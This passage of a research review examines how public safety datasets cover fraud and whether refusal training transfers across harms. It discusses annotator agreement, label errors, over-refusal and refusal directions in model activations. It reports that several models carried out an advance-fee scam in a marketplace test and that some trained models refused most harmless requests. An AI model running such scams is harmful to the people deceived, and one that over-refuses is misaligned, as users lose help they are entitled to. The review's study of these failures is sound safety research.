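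The zero point also seems easier to learn than the ranking. On held-out BeaverTails data, the cost model put answers on the correct side of zero 95.6% of the time but identified the more harmful answer in 74.4% of pairs.

Developers can also use the labels to reverse or remove bad pairs. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that Cherednichenko and Klypa describe, reverses a pair if only the preferred answer is unsafe and discards it if both are. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) applies a similar filter to data for a model that corrects harmful answers. It keeps a SafeRLHF pair only if exactly one answer is safe, and a BeaverTails question only if it has at least one safe and one unsafe answer.

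Filtering prevents a scam letter from being taught as the right answer, but it can reduce coverage. Suppose the model that wrote the answers helped with a certain scam in 80% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, two answers would both be unsafe 64% of the time, and the filter would then remove the scam from the data. With six answers, about the average in BeaverTails, all would be unsafe only 26% of the time. The scams that the original model helped with most often are therefore the most likely to disappear. PKU-SafeRLHF may lose fewer scams than this calculation suggests, because its builders picked second answers that differed from the first.

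### How the guidelines treat dishonest answers

The instructions for annotators ranking BeaverTails answers begin with the common goal that models should be honest, helpful and harmless, but then include the statement "we do not consider Honesty". The exceptions are matters such as law, morality and personal safety, where honesty counts as part of safety.

This rule mainly concerns whether the model's own statements are true, and an obvious scam falls under the exception for law. The rule is less clear for milder dishonesty. Annotators might disagree about whether a fake restaurant review is a moral issue or an untruth to ignore. They could still mark the review as unsafe in the earlier labelling step, since "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" includes deception.

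When two answers are about equally safe, annotators are advised to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more balanced view, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. These criteria make sense for a question about politics, but they could favour the more convincing of two fakes. An invented review that praises the food and complains about a slow waiter is more balanced than five lines of praise, and diners are more likely to believe it. For scam letters, the criteria can conflict, since making a letter less ambiguous might increase its legal risk.

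The guidance on refusals is better. It accepts a flat refusal as safe but ranks a refusal higher if it also gives advice, facts or the legal position. The best reply to a request for a lottery scam letter would therefore decline and perhaps explain that a real prize never requires a fee.

Ji and colleagues have annotators rank helpfulness separately and tell them to disregard law and morality when they do. If a user asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and workable plan counts as more helpful. PKU-SafeRLHF puts accuracy first, but its guidelines also rank harmful answers by quality. In one example, two answers explain how to steal corporate secrets, and one ranks higher because it gives the same information in fewer words.

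Separating the rankings is reasonable because it lets a developer reward helpfulness while limiting harm. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way did better on both measures than a model trained on a single combined ranking. But someone might use only the helpfulness ranking, which would train a model to write better scams.

### How often annotators agree

In the full version of BeaverTails, annotators agreed on safety 81.68% of the time, but they agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time and on which was more helpful 62.39% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time on any of these questions, so agreement on harmlessness was not much better than chance.

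Annotators probably mostly disagreed about harmlessness when the two answers were both safe or both unsafe. They had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. That rule should settle the choice between a scam letter and a refusal, but it doesn't help them choose between two scam letters.

*CourtGuard* (2026), a study of automated safety checks, takes the 81.68% agreement rate as a sign that many of the cases are borderline. Ordinary mistakes could also explain it. The researchers aimed for annotators to agree with them at least 90% of the time. If two annotators each agreed with the researchers 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other 82% of the time, almost exactly the reported figure.

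The full version of BeaverTails has about three labels per answer. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among three annotators would be right about 97% of the time. If the cases are borderline, people will keep disagreeing about the same answers, and voting will help much less. Fake reviews are more likely than lottery letters to be borderline. The smaller BeaverTails-30k has only one annotator per answer, so its users can't take a vote.

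BeaverTails annotators also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3. A developer could use these ratings to find fraud examples that need to be reviewed again.

None of the agreement figures is specific to fraud. Anyone with the full dataset could calculate agreement for the broader category that contains financial crime, but not for fraud alone.

### GPT-4 as assistant and inspector

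Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 to try to make the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF more consistent. It recommended labels to the annotators and checked 20% of their finished work, and a batch passed if at least 80% of the checked labels were right. Human inspectors and researchers checked further samples.

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers, which supports using it to assist annotators. Using it for the first inspection as well is riskier, because it could miss its own mistakes. If GPT-4 suggested "safe" for a fake review and the annotator accepted the suggestion, GPT-4 would probably approve the label during the inspection. The human inspections could catch the error, but they covered only part of the data. An annotator's agreement with GPT-4 is also weak evidence that a label is correct if the annotator has already seen GPT-4's answer.

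Annotators may also have removed some fraud examples, because the guidelines let them withdraw pairs they couldn't judge. Accepted reasons included questions that need expert knowledge of finance, so an annotator might reasonably withdraw two versions of a complicated investment fraud. Another was creative writing with no clearly better answer, which could apply to a pair of invented restaurant reviews. Simple scams such as lottery letters were more likely to remain, since judging them takes no financial expertise.

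### Studies of label errors

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The model rated 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe, which suggests that the data is a very poor guide to what a good answer looks like.

The 82.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the dataset's own labels. The error rates that Ji and colleagues report for several moderation models imply that about 45% of the answers in their test set were unsafe. If annotators ranked safe answers above unsafe ones, an unsafe answer could be chosen only when both were unsafe, which couldn't happen in more than about 45% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini may have been much stricter than the annotators, or may have reacted to the harmful question as well as the answer. Or the chosen answers may have come from the helpfulness ranking, although Kumar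 and colleagues describe them as the safer ones. The figure is therefore more useful as a reason to check the labels than as an estimate of how many are wrong.

The same study found that 87.2% of rejected answers in single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dataset were safe. This doesn't contradict the 2024 audit, which rated the chosen answers in the harmlessness pairs. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in their sample means less helpful, not less safe, which is true of the pairs that workers ranked for helpfulness.

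Neither study reports errors on fraud or deception separately. The newer study's judging policy covers dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. Fraud could count as dangerous content, but a judge following this list might easily rate a polite scam letter as safe.

That would affect the cleaned dataset that Kumar and colleagues released, which keeps only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. If the judge rated a polite scam letter safe, the filter would remove a good training example that pairs the letter with a firm refusal. It could also keep a pair that has the polite letter as the right answer and an openly criminal letter as the wrong one. Without a clear rule on fraud, cleaning could therefore make this part of the data worse.

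Confused answers may be less common in the newer datasets. The 2024 audit's classifier rated 19% of BeaverTails' harmless answers as unhelpful, compared with 44.5% in the HH harmlessness pairs, although the auditors had trained it only on Anthropic's data. Ji and colleagues report 32% fewer garbled or unclear answers in PKU-SafeRLHF than in BeaverTails.

### The case for relative judgements

Relative judgements are easy to collect because a project can start without first agreeing on 14 or 19 categories. A worker can compare two replies without a written definition of harm, and someone who has never worked in a bank may still see that one impostor's script is more dangerous than another. These judgements aren't necessarily more reliable, though. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed far more often on the safe or unsafe label than on the ranking.

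Training on comparisons can also reduce harm even when many chosen answers are poor. Ji and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The trained version won 66% of the comparisons on harmlessness, where 50% would mean no improvement. The researchers noticed that models trained on this data often declined to respond or left out detail, which probably explains some of the gain.

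Training on rankings as well as labels also makes models more harmless than training on labels alone. The version trained on BeaverTails with both rankings and safety labels won 83% of the harmlessness comparisons. When the researchers replaced its cost model with classifiers for the 14 harm categories, the figure fell to 65% at best. More recently, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF made a range of open models much more resistant to harmful requests. Of the existing methods, DPO and SafeDPO reduced harm the most, but they also caused more over-refusal.

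Poor pairs can still be useful because a reward model learns from all its pairs together. Suppose annotators prefer a vague scam letter to a precise one, and in another pair they prefer a refusal to a vague letter. If each gap in score is 1, the refusal scores 2 more than the precise letter, and the formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred to that letter, even though no annotator compared the two. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards the highest-scoring answer it can produce, which would be the refusal.

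This works only if the data contains a refusal that the reward model can connect to the scam. If both responses in every fraud pair are scam letters, the reward model has to generalize from refusals of other harmful requests, such as help with theft or hacking.

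## Does refusal training on one kind of harm carry over to fraud?

Training a model to refuse one kind of harm usually makes it refuse others too, but much of that effect can come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. No published experiment appears to add or remove only fraud examples, so how much carries over to fraud is unknown.

This carry-over, or transfer, determines whether it matters that a dataset has few examples of fraud. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 refusals of harmful requests, and only 50 concern fraud. Those 50 may be enough if the model learns from the other 9,950 that it shouldn't help people harm each other. But if it learns each kind of harm separately, it will refuse only the scam requests that resemble those 50.

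Transfer to fraud is useful only if the model still helps with legitimate requests. A model that refuses to write a lottery scam letter because it now refuses to write any letter about money has not learned to recognize fraud.

### How far a few hundred examples go

The early evidence for transfer was that a model needed few safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 random questions from Anthropic's red-team data and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers. They thought the answers in existing datasets were too generic to teach reasonable refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred were enough to make Meta's LLaMA substantially safer, but too many led to over-refusal.

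A few hundred examples can't cover every harm in detail, so the models must have generalised to some extent. But the questions came from all the topics in Anthropic's data. If one in 20 involved fraud, 300 examples would include about 15 on the subject. The result suggests that a model can learn from a few examples of a topic, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn without any.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same collection to test whether the mix of harm categories matters. They had a language model label the examples by type of harm, then compared random samples with samples that drew equally from every category. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on each sample, they scored its answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

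| Safety examples added | Harm score, random sample | Harm score, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered far more than their balance across categories. Increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 250 more than halved the harm score, while balancing the categories never lowered it by more than 0.16. This is mild evidence against the thin-coverage explanation, since having fewer examples of some categories did little damage overall. But the test prompts cover 14 categories, so poor performance on one would barely change the average. The random samples also contained a mix of harms, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a category is missing altogether.

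Some results suggest that a small set of examples has limits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several models on 256 safety examples from the same collection. Llama 3.1, trained with ordinary refusals as the answers, complied with 2% of the requests in each of two tests of plainly harmful requests, but with 27% in SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench's 44 classes include many less obvious harms, so the gap fits the idea that refusal carries over less well to them. However, some of those classes, such as legal advice, cover requests that a model might reasonably answer, and the 27% is an average, so the rate for the ten fraud requests could be much higher or lower.

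Some larger projects don't show whether refusal training on one kind of harm carries over to fraud. Maini and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% by building safety into the first stage of training. Besides adding refusals, they changed several other parts of the training data. The refusals covered fraud along with many other harms, so the improvement could have come from direct training on each harm rather than carryover.

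### Training on politics alone

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing transfer in *Safety for Whom?* because their harmful examples all concerned one subject, politics. They wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics.

The researchers generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts and instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to write its own refusals. A separate classifier checked that each answer was a refusal. In an earlier version with one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of prompts produced no usable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.20%, which kept the most difficult prompts in the training data.

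After training on these refusals, the model declined 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. It also gave fewer unsafe answers on other subjects. Across three broad tests of harmful requests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Taken alone, this would be very strong evidence that refusal training carries over to other harms.

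But the model also began refusing many more harmless requests. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a running computer program. The model refused 2% of them before training and 74% afterwards. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all three harmfulness tests, even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the safety gain from the rise in false refusals.

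Over-refusal alone could explain most of the drop in unsafe answers. If the training had taught the model nothing about other harms and only made it refuse about three-quarters of all risky-sounding requests, unsafe answers would have fallen from 26% to about 7%. The actual figure was far lower, which could mean that some real transfer occurred. It could also mean that the harmful prompts sounded more alarming than the XSTest prompts, so a model reacting to alarming language refused more of them.

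### What remained when false refusals fell

The researchers also trained versions of the model on political refusals mixed with about 5,000 harmless requests. On the harmless requests, training penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The table compares results late in training. The last two rows are averages of two runs, and their sets of political refusals differ slightly.

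| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Unsafe answers on broader tests | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Political refusals and harmless requests | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

When the training mixture included harmless requests, the model still refused most requests for political manipulation, and false refusals almost returned to their original level. But unsafe answers on other subjects rose to 20.6%, leaving only about a fifth of the original improvement. This is the best available estimate, and it suggests that most of the effect was not selective.

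The estimate may be too low, because training the model to stay close to its old behaviour could also have weakened some real transfer. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed a similar pattern. After training on a comparable mixture, it refused 79.2% of harmful political prompts, but its rate of unsafe answers on other subjects fell only from 58.3% to 45.5%.

Training on many kinds of harm seems to work better than training on one. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with those of ThinkSafe, an earlier method that uses the same model and a similar recipe but trains on general harmful prompts. In ThinkSafe's published results, an average of 5.6% of answers on the same three tests were unsafe, and the model refused only 1.2% of XSTest prompts. The researchers couldn't confirm that the prompts and settings were identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest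 that training on a harm directly works better than relying on transfer from politics.

They also tried harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as academic questions about morphine. These reduced false refusals, but the paper is inconsistent about what happened to unsafe answers, which fell according to the text but rose from near zero according to a figure caption.

Another approach was to train on boundary examples, which are prompts close to the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. For example, one harmless test prompt asks what role Australia's border force played in a refugee policy, and its harmful counterpart asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious. Adding about 5,000 harmless boundary examples to the training data cut false refusals on new prompts of this kind from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful counterparts also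 fell, but only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

The benefit was limited to the subject the examples covered. In another comparison, adding boundary examples left false refusals on XSTest at 13.2% and barely changed unsafe answers on other subjects. A model that has learned which political requests to refuse therefore probably hasn't learned to tell a bank's own phone script from an impostor's, though the study has no separate results for fraud.

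### How harmless wording becomes a cue

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why refusal spreads to harmless requests. Most of the wording in a harmful request is usually harmless. In the paper's main example, a user wants help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the pretence is harmful, but training links the refusal to the whole request. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product can all become cues for refusal, which the researchers call refusal triggers.

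To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests, keeping everything except the harm. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had very little tendency to refuse, using this formula:

Total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer, which is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful reply for harmless ones. When α is 1, only the refusals count. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten, harmless requests. After training with α at 1, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2 and ordinary harmless instructions in the mixture, it refused 71.4%. This fell to 45.4% for looser rewrites that kept only the general idea, so refusals became less common as the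 wording moved further from the training data.

Xue and colleagues then replaced roughly 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions with 248 examples based on the rewritten requests. The table shows the results for the same model.

| Test | Before training | With ordinary harmless data | With matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| General chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
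| Harmless *JailbreakBench* requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The model trained with ordinary harmless data refused nearly everything in SORRY-Bench, presumably including the fraud requests. But it also refused nearly every maths problem, so refusing to write a scam letter wouldn't show that it recognised fraud. A safety score can't demonstrate transfer unless the same model also answers harmless requests.

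With the matched data, the model went back to answering maths problems and still refused 92% of SORRY-Bench requests, so at least some of its refusal was selective. The harmful training requests covered more than one subject, which may be why the model kept more of its safety gain here than in the politics experiment. But over-refusal was still a serious problem. False refusals stayed at or above their original level on every test in this experiment, although the paper describes them as falling below it. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount unusual answers.

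Models seem to over-refuse easily on the subject of money. Kim and Kim separated refusals into a standard statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow. They trained five versions of a model on the same harmful requests. Each version's training refusals included the statement only when the request contained that version's chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). They then tested each version on 50 harmless questions for every word.

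A version of Llama 3.1 trained on reasons alone answered 60% of the harmless money questions. Attaching the statement to requests containing "money" cut this to 36%, but attaching it to requests containing any of the other four words also cut it to 42%, so most of the drop didn't depend on pairing the statement with "money". Harmless questions containing "shoot" were much less affected, with 88% to 90% answered unless "shoot" was the chosen word. Each group has only 50 questions, so small differences mean little, but three of the four models tested already answered the money questions least often before any statements were added.

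More specific explanations reduced refusals of harmless prompts. Llama answered 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the explanations named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, and 66% when they only mentioned "this kind of behavior". With the specific explanations, it also complied with slightly more harmful requests, but no more than 5% on two tests. This fits the BeaverTails guidance, which ranks refusals that add facts or advice above flat refusals.

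### Fraud requests with no alarming words

These findings suggest that refusal training could leave a model both too lenient and too strict about fraud. Many public datasets state the dishonest purpose openly, so a model may learn to refuse requests that contain words such as "scam", "fake" and "victims", and help a fraudster who leaves them out. It may also learn to refuse the ordinary business language that appears alongside those words, and turn away a bank that wants a letter to its customers.

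Without alarming words, the fee would still show that the lottery letter is a scam, but the bank script and the restaurant reviews could seem innocent. The harmless version of the reviews that GPT-4o would be asked to write might be identical to the original.

Matched pairs therefore work only when the harmful and harmless requests differ in some visible way, as they do in the politics study. If a café owner and a web designer type the same words, labelling one request harmful and the other harmless gives the model contradictory training. The examples would need more context, such as an earlier message in which the owner says the reviews will go on a public website.

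### One refusal signal or several?

Researchers can also study transfer by looking inside models. As a model processes a request, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a "direction" that separates the two groups.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction in the model's activations largely controlled refusal. If that direction alone controlled refusal, refusal training on any one kind of harm would probably affect refusal of fraud too.

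Later work found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified groups of related refusal directions with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including one based on SORRY-Bench's crime-related requests. Most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

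Despite these differences, strengthening almost any of the directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core and differ in smaller features specific to a subject or style. Suppressing the crime direction removed 14% to 48% of refusals on a mixed test, depending on the model, while suppressing a direction based on all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87%.

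A shared core would explain why political training made Qwen3-8B refuse so many other requests. If training mainly strengthens the core, a model should refuse more requests for help with fraud, but also more harmless requests. Teaching it to tell a scam from a genuine letter probably also depends on the more specific features. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Joad and colleagues didn't train their models on one harm and test them on another.

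Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked at fraud more directly. They studied 11 categories in three models, including "Fraud and deception", which covers identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting. For each category, they computed a harm direction from 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from all the categories together, then removed it from each category's own direction:

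Fraud-specific part = v − (v · g)g

Here v is the fraud direction, g is the general harm direction scaled to a length of 1, and v · g measures how far v extends in the direction of g. For example, if v is (3, 1) and g is (1, 0), then v · g is 3. Subtracting the part that fraud shares with harm in general, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) as the fraud-specific part.

Park and colleagues added each category's specific part to the model's internal state while the model read a harmless instruction, then asked it whether the instruction could cause harm. The parts specific to hate and adult content often changed the answer to yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. They describe the effects of the other five categories, which include fraud and economic harm, as weak or nearly absent. The ranking was similar in all three models.

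This suggests that models recognise fraud as harmful mainly through the general signal, so if a request doesn't trigger that signal, they may have little else to recognise it by. Thin training data on fraud could explain the result, but there are other possible explanations. Fraud may resemble the average harm more closely than hate speech does, in which case less would remain after subtracting the general direction. Two of the 11 categories in the general direction also concern fraud, so subtracting it probably removed some of the fraud signal. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt, which excludes any fraud that the models failed to refuse.

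### The missing experiment

The closest studies either train on one subject other than fraud, as in the politics experiment, or vary the balance of many subjects at once. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same number of refusals, with fraud examples in one set and other harms in their place in the other. If both models refused new scam requests equally often and answered harmless requests equally well, the fraud examples would add little.

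Before its political training, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers only about a quarter of the time, so it may already have learned to refuse fraud. If so, the political examples could have only strengthened a tendency it already had. Kim and Kim avoided much of this problem by starting with base models, which had not yet had instruction training.

Removing only the fraud examples would also be difficult, because broad categories such as those in BeaverTails mix fraud with other crimes, so someone would have to read and relabel the examples first. The test would need more than SORRY-Bench's ten fraud requests, since one changed answer would move the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

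### What transfer predicts for the three requests

Refusal training should transfer best to the lottery letter. The fee makes the letter resemble theft, and public datasets contain many requests about theft. A model with good general refusal training should decline to write the letter even if its training data included few lottery scams. Over-refusal may be the bigger risk, especially for people who want a suspicious letter checked.

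For the bank script, the prediction depends on the wording. If the user says the aim is to get customers' login details, training on privacy and hacking should carry over. If the user only asks for a script in which the fraud team calls a customer, little in the request marks it as fraud. The answer will then probably depend on how readily the model refuses in general, so it will either refuse both the real bank and an impostor or help both. More refusals on unrelated subjects would make the model stricter without helping it tell the two apart. Training on pairs of legitimate and fraudulent bank requests might help if the difference shows in the text, for instance in whether the caller asks for a security code.

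Transfer should help least with the invented reviews. A cheerful paragraph about a restaurant has almost nothing in common with violence, theft or hate speech, so a model would probably write it unless the user admitted that the customers didn't exist. Training directly on fake reviews should make the most difference for this kind of request, mainly by teaching the model to refuse when the user reveals the deception. If the user doesn't reveal it, a model that refuses the café owner will also refuse the web designer.

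## Does coverage explain uneven refusal of fraud requests?

Thin coverage in public datasets probably explains little of the difference in how models handle fraud requests. Refusal rates vary greatly between developers and even between versions of the same model. Models also reliably refuse requests on some topics that have very few public examples. Coverage may matter more for fraud that looks like ordinary business, but nobody appears to have tested that directly.

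### How uneven the results are

The marketplace test in *I Do Intend to Deliver* is good recent evidence that models differ. Every model got the same plain instructions to offer free patio furniture and get the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The table shows how each model's 120 conversations ended.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Buyer left, or nothing settled |
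|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 2 | 104 | 13 |
| GLM | 0 | 10 | 102 | 8 |
| Kimi | 13 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| Nemotron | 0 | 1 | 92 | 27 |
| GPT | 0 | 29 | 90 | 1 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 89 | 19 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 41 | 78 | 1 |
| Muse | 55 | 1 | 58 | 6 |
| Opus | 7 | 88 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus refused only slightly more often than Qwen, but the scam succeeded in 25 of its conversations, compared with 89 of Qwen's, because Opus usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Like refusals, payments are an imperfect measure of safety. Each model also played the buyer, so a low number of payments could partly reflect a suspicious buyer.

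These conversations all involve one scam, so they can't show whether models are more lenient about some kinds of fraud than others. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared three kinds in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company executives, and graded how usable each answer was from 1 (a refusal) to 6, where 4 meant the material was ready for immediate use.

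When the requests stated a criminal purpose, the average grade was 1.17 for identity theft, 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for executive impersonation, so models mostly refused or gave generic information. They helped slightly more with the two scams that depend on deceiving people than with identity theft, where the requests were more technical.

Older results from SORRY-Bench, which cover 56 models, also vary widely. Claude 2.1 refused every request in the 24 classes on hate speech and crime, including all ten fraud requests. Xie and colleagues also found that eight models, including several from the French company Mistral, fulfilled more than half of the benchmark's requests, "even on well-recognized harmful topics" such as fraud.

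When Xie and colleagues averaged the results for each class over all the models, fraud fell between the extremes. Models fulfilled 9% to 11% of requests in the three classes they refused most (harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes) and 74% to 80% in the three they refused least (legal advice, promotion of religious beliefs and promotion of ethical beliefs).

### How little ten requests can show

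Ten requests per class are too few to measure how a model handles fraud with any precision. Suppose a model fulfils three of the ten. One common formula for a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of requests (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%, so the model might help with fraud rarely or more often than not. Even if it refused all ten requests, its true fulfilment rate could be as high as 28%. With 100 requests and the same observed rate, the interval would narrow to 22% to 40%.

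Small classes also make it hard to compare fraud with related topics. If a model fulfilled three of ten fraud requests and six of ten false advertising requests, the difference would be weak evidence that it is more lenient about false advertising. According to Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the model treated the two classes identically.

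The formula also assumes that the ten requests are a random sample of all fraud requests. One person seems to have collected them, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testing more models doesn't help with this, because they all answer the same ten requests.

Newer benchmarks can have the same problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, judged at most 200 answers per model across 14 harm categories, or about 14 per category if the requests were evenly spread.

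### Which models used the public data?

Records of which models trained on public safety data are incomplete. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, more than 200 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face are listed as trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, though many may be research experiments. They also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset's original study and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare methods of training on human preferences, or cited the study as background.

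Llama 2 is the clearest case of a major model trained on Anthropic's red-team data. As Harandizadeh and colleagues reported, Meta used the data in the model's safety training. The audit makes a weaker claim about Llama 2 and Google's Gemini, that their training adopted the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness that the dataset had introduced. A developer can adopt those aims without using any of Anthropic's preference pairs, so this isn't evidence that Gemini was trained on them.

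Developers use some public data to train classifiers that screen conversations, and NVIDIA's safety models are one example. If that data lacks fraud examples, the classifier could let a scam request through to the chatbot, but this wouldn't affect what the chatbot itself had learned to refuse.

The fraud tests record the version and settings of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Grok, but not the safety data used to train them. To judge whether coverage explains uneven refusals, an outsider would need to know whether the developer used a dataset such as BeaverTails, which fraud examples it kept, what answers it paired with them and how much private data it added. Developers rarely publish these details. Being able to download a model doesn't necessarily help, because its weights don't include a list of its training examples.

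Without this information, nobody can check whether the models that ran the marketplace scam were trained on fewer fraud examples than Grok. The alternative is to train models on known data and see what changes.

### The nearest causal test

The 2024 audit did this with the Helpful and Harmless dataset, although not for fraud. Chehbouni and colleagues chose three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had not had extensive safety training. They trained each model on three versions of the data:

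- only the pairs about helpfulness
- the full dataset
- the full dataset without any prompt containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young"

They then tested the models on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts and generated 25 answers to each.

| Model and training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large, full data | 33.7% | 61.2% |
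| GPT-2 large, identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, full data | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, full data | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B, identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness pairs taught all three models to refuse. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from GPT-2 large after training on the full data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. The auditors searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in expressions of confusion, so they probably counted some confused answers as refusals.

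In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues swapped each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 large trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those with the word "older" and 30% of those with "young". Both words tend to appear in a positive light in the helpfulness pairs. When the identity prompts were removed from training, the model refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term.

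This is fairly good evidence that the mix of topics in a dataset can change which requests a model refuses. The evidence would be stronger with a fourth version of the data that left out the same number of prompts at random. Removing the identity prompts also made the dataset smaller and reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models, so some of the change may have come from having less data.

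The result is also hard to apply to fraud. Software can find every prompt that contains "Muslim", but not every fraud request. The main effect was on harmless requests, so the closest parallel would be a model refusing to write ordinary bank letters. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on few fraud examples would agree to write scams.

### What thin coverage would predict

Coverage doesn't appear to be the main cause of uneven refusal across broad categories of harm. If it were, models would refuse harms with many public examples more often than harms with few. Self-harm and child abuse are the two rarest labels in BeaverTails, much less common than the category that includes fraud. Yet child-related crimes were among the three classes that models refused most in SORRY-Bench, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models declined about 91% of requests about suicide and self-harm.

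The comparison is rough, because many of these models may never have trained on BeaverTails and their developers may have added private data on the most serious harms. But it suggests that having few public examples of a harm doesn't by itself lead to weak refusal.

Some models are much stricter than others, and in SORRY-Bench much of that difference applied across topics. Xie and colleagues compared models' fulfilment rates across classes and found that a model that refused one kind of request generally refused others too. Medical and legal advice were the clearest exceptions. A model that often helps with fraud is therefore likely to be lenient in general, which a shortage of fraud examples wouldn't explain.

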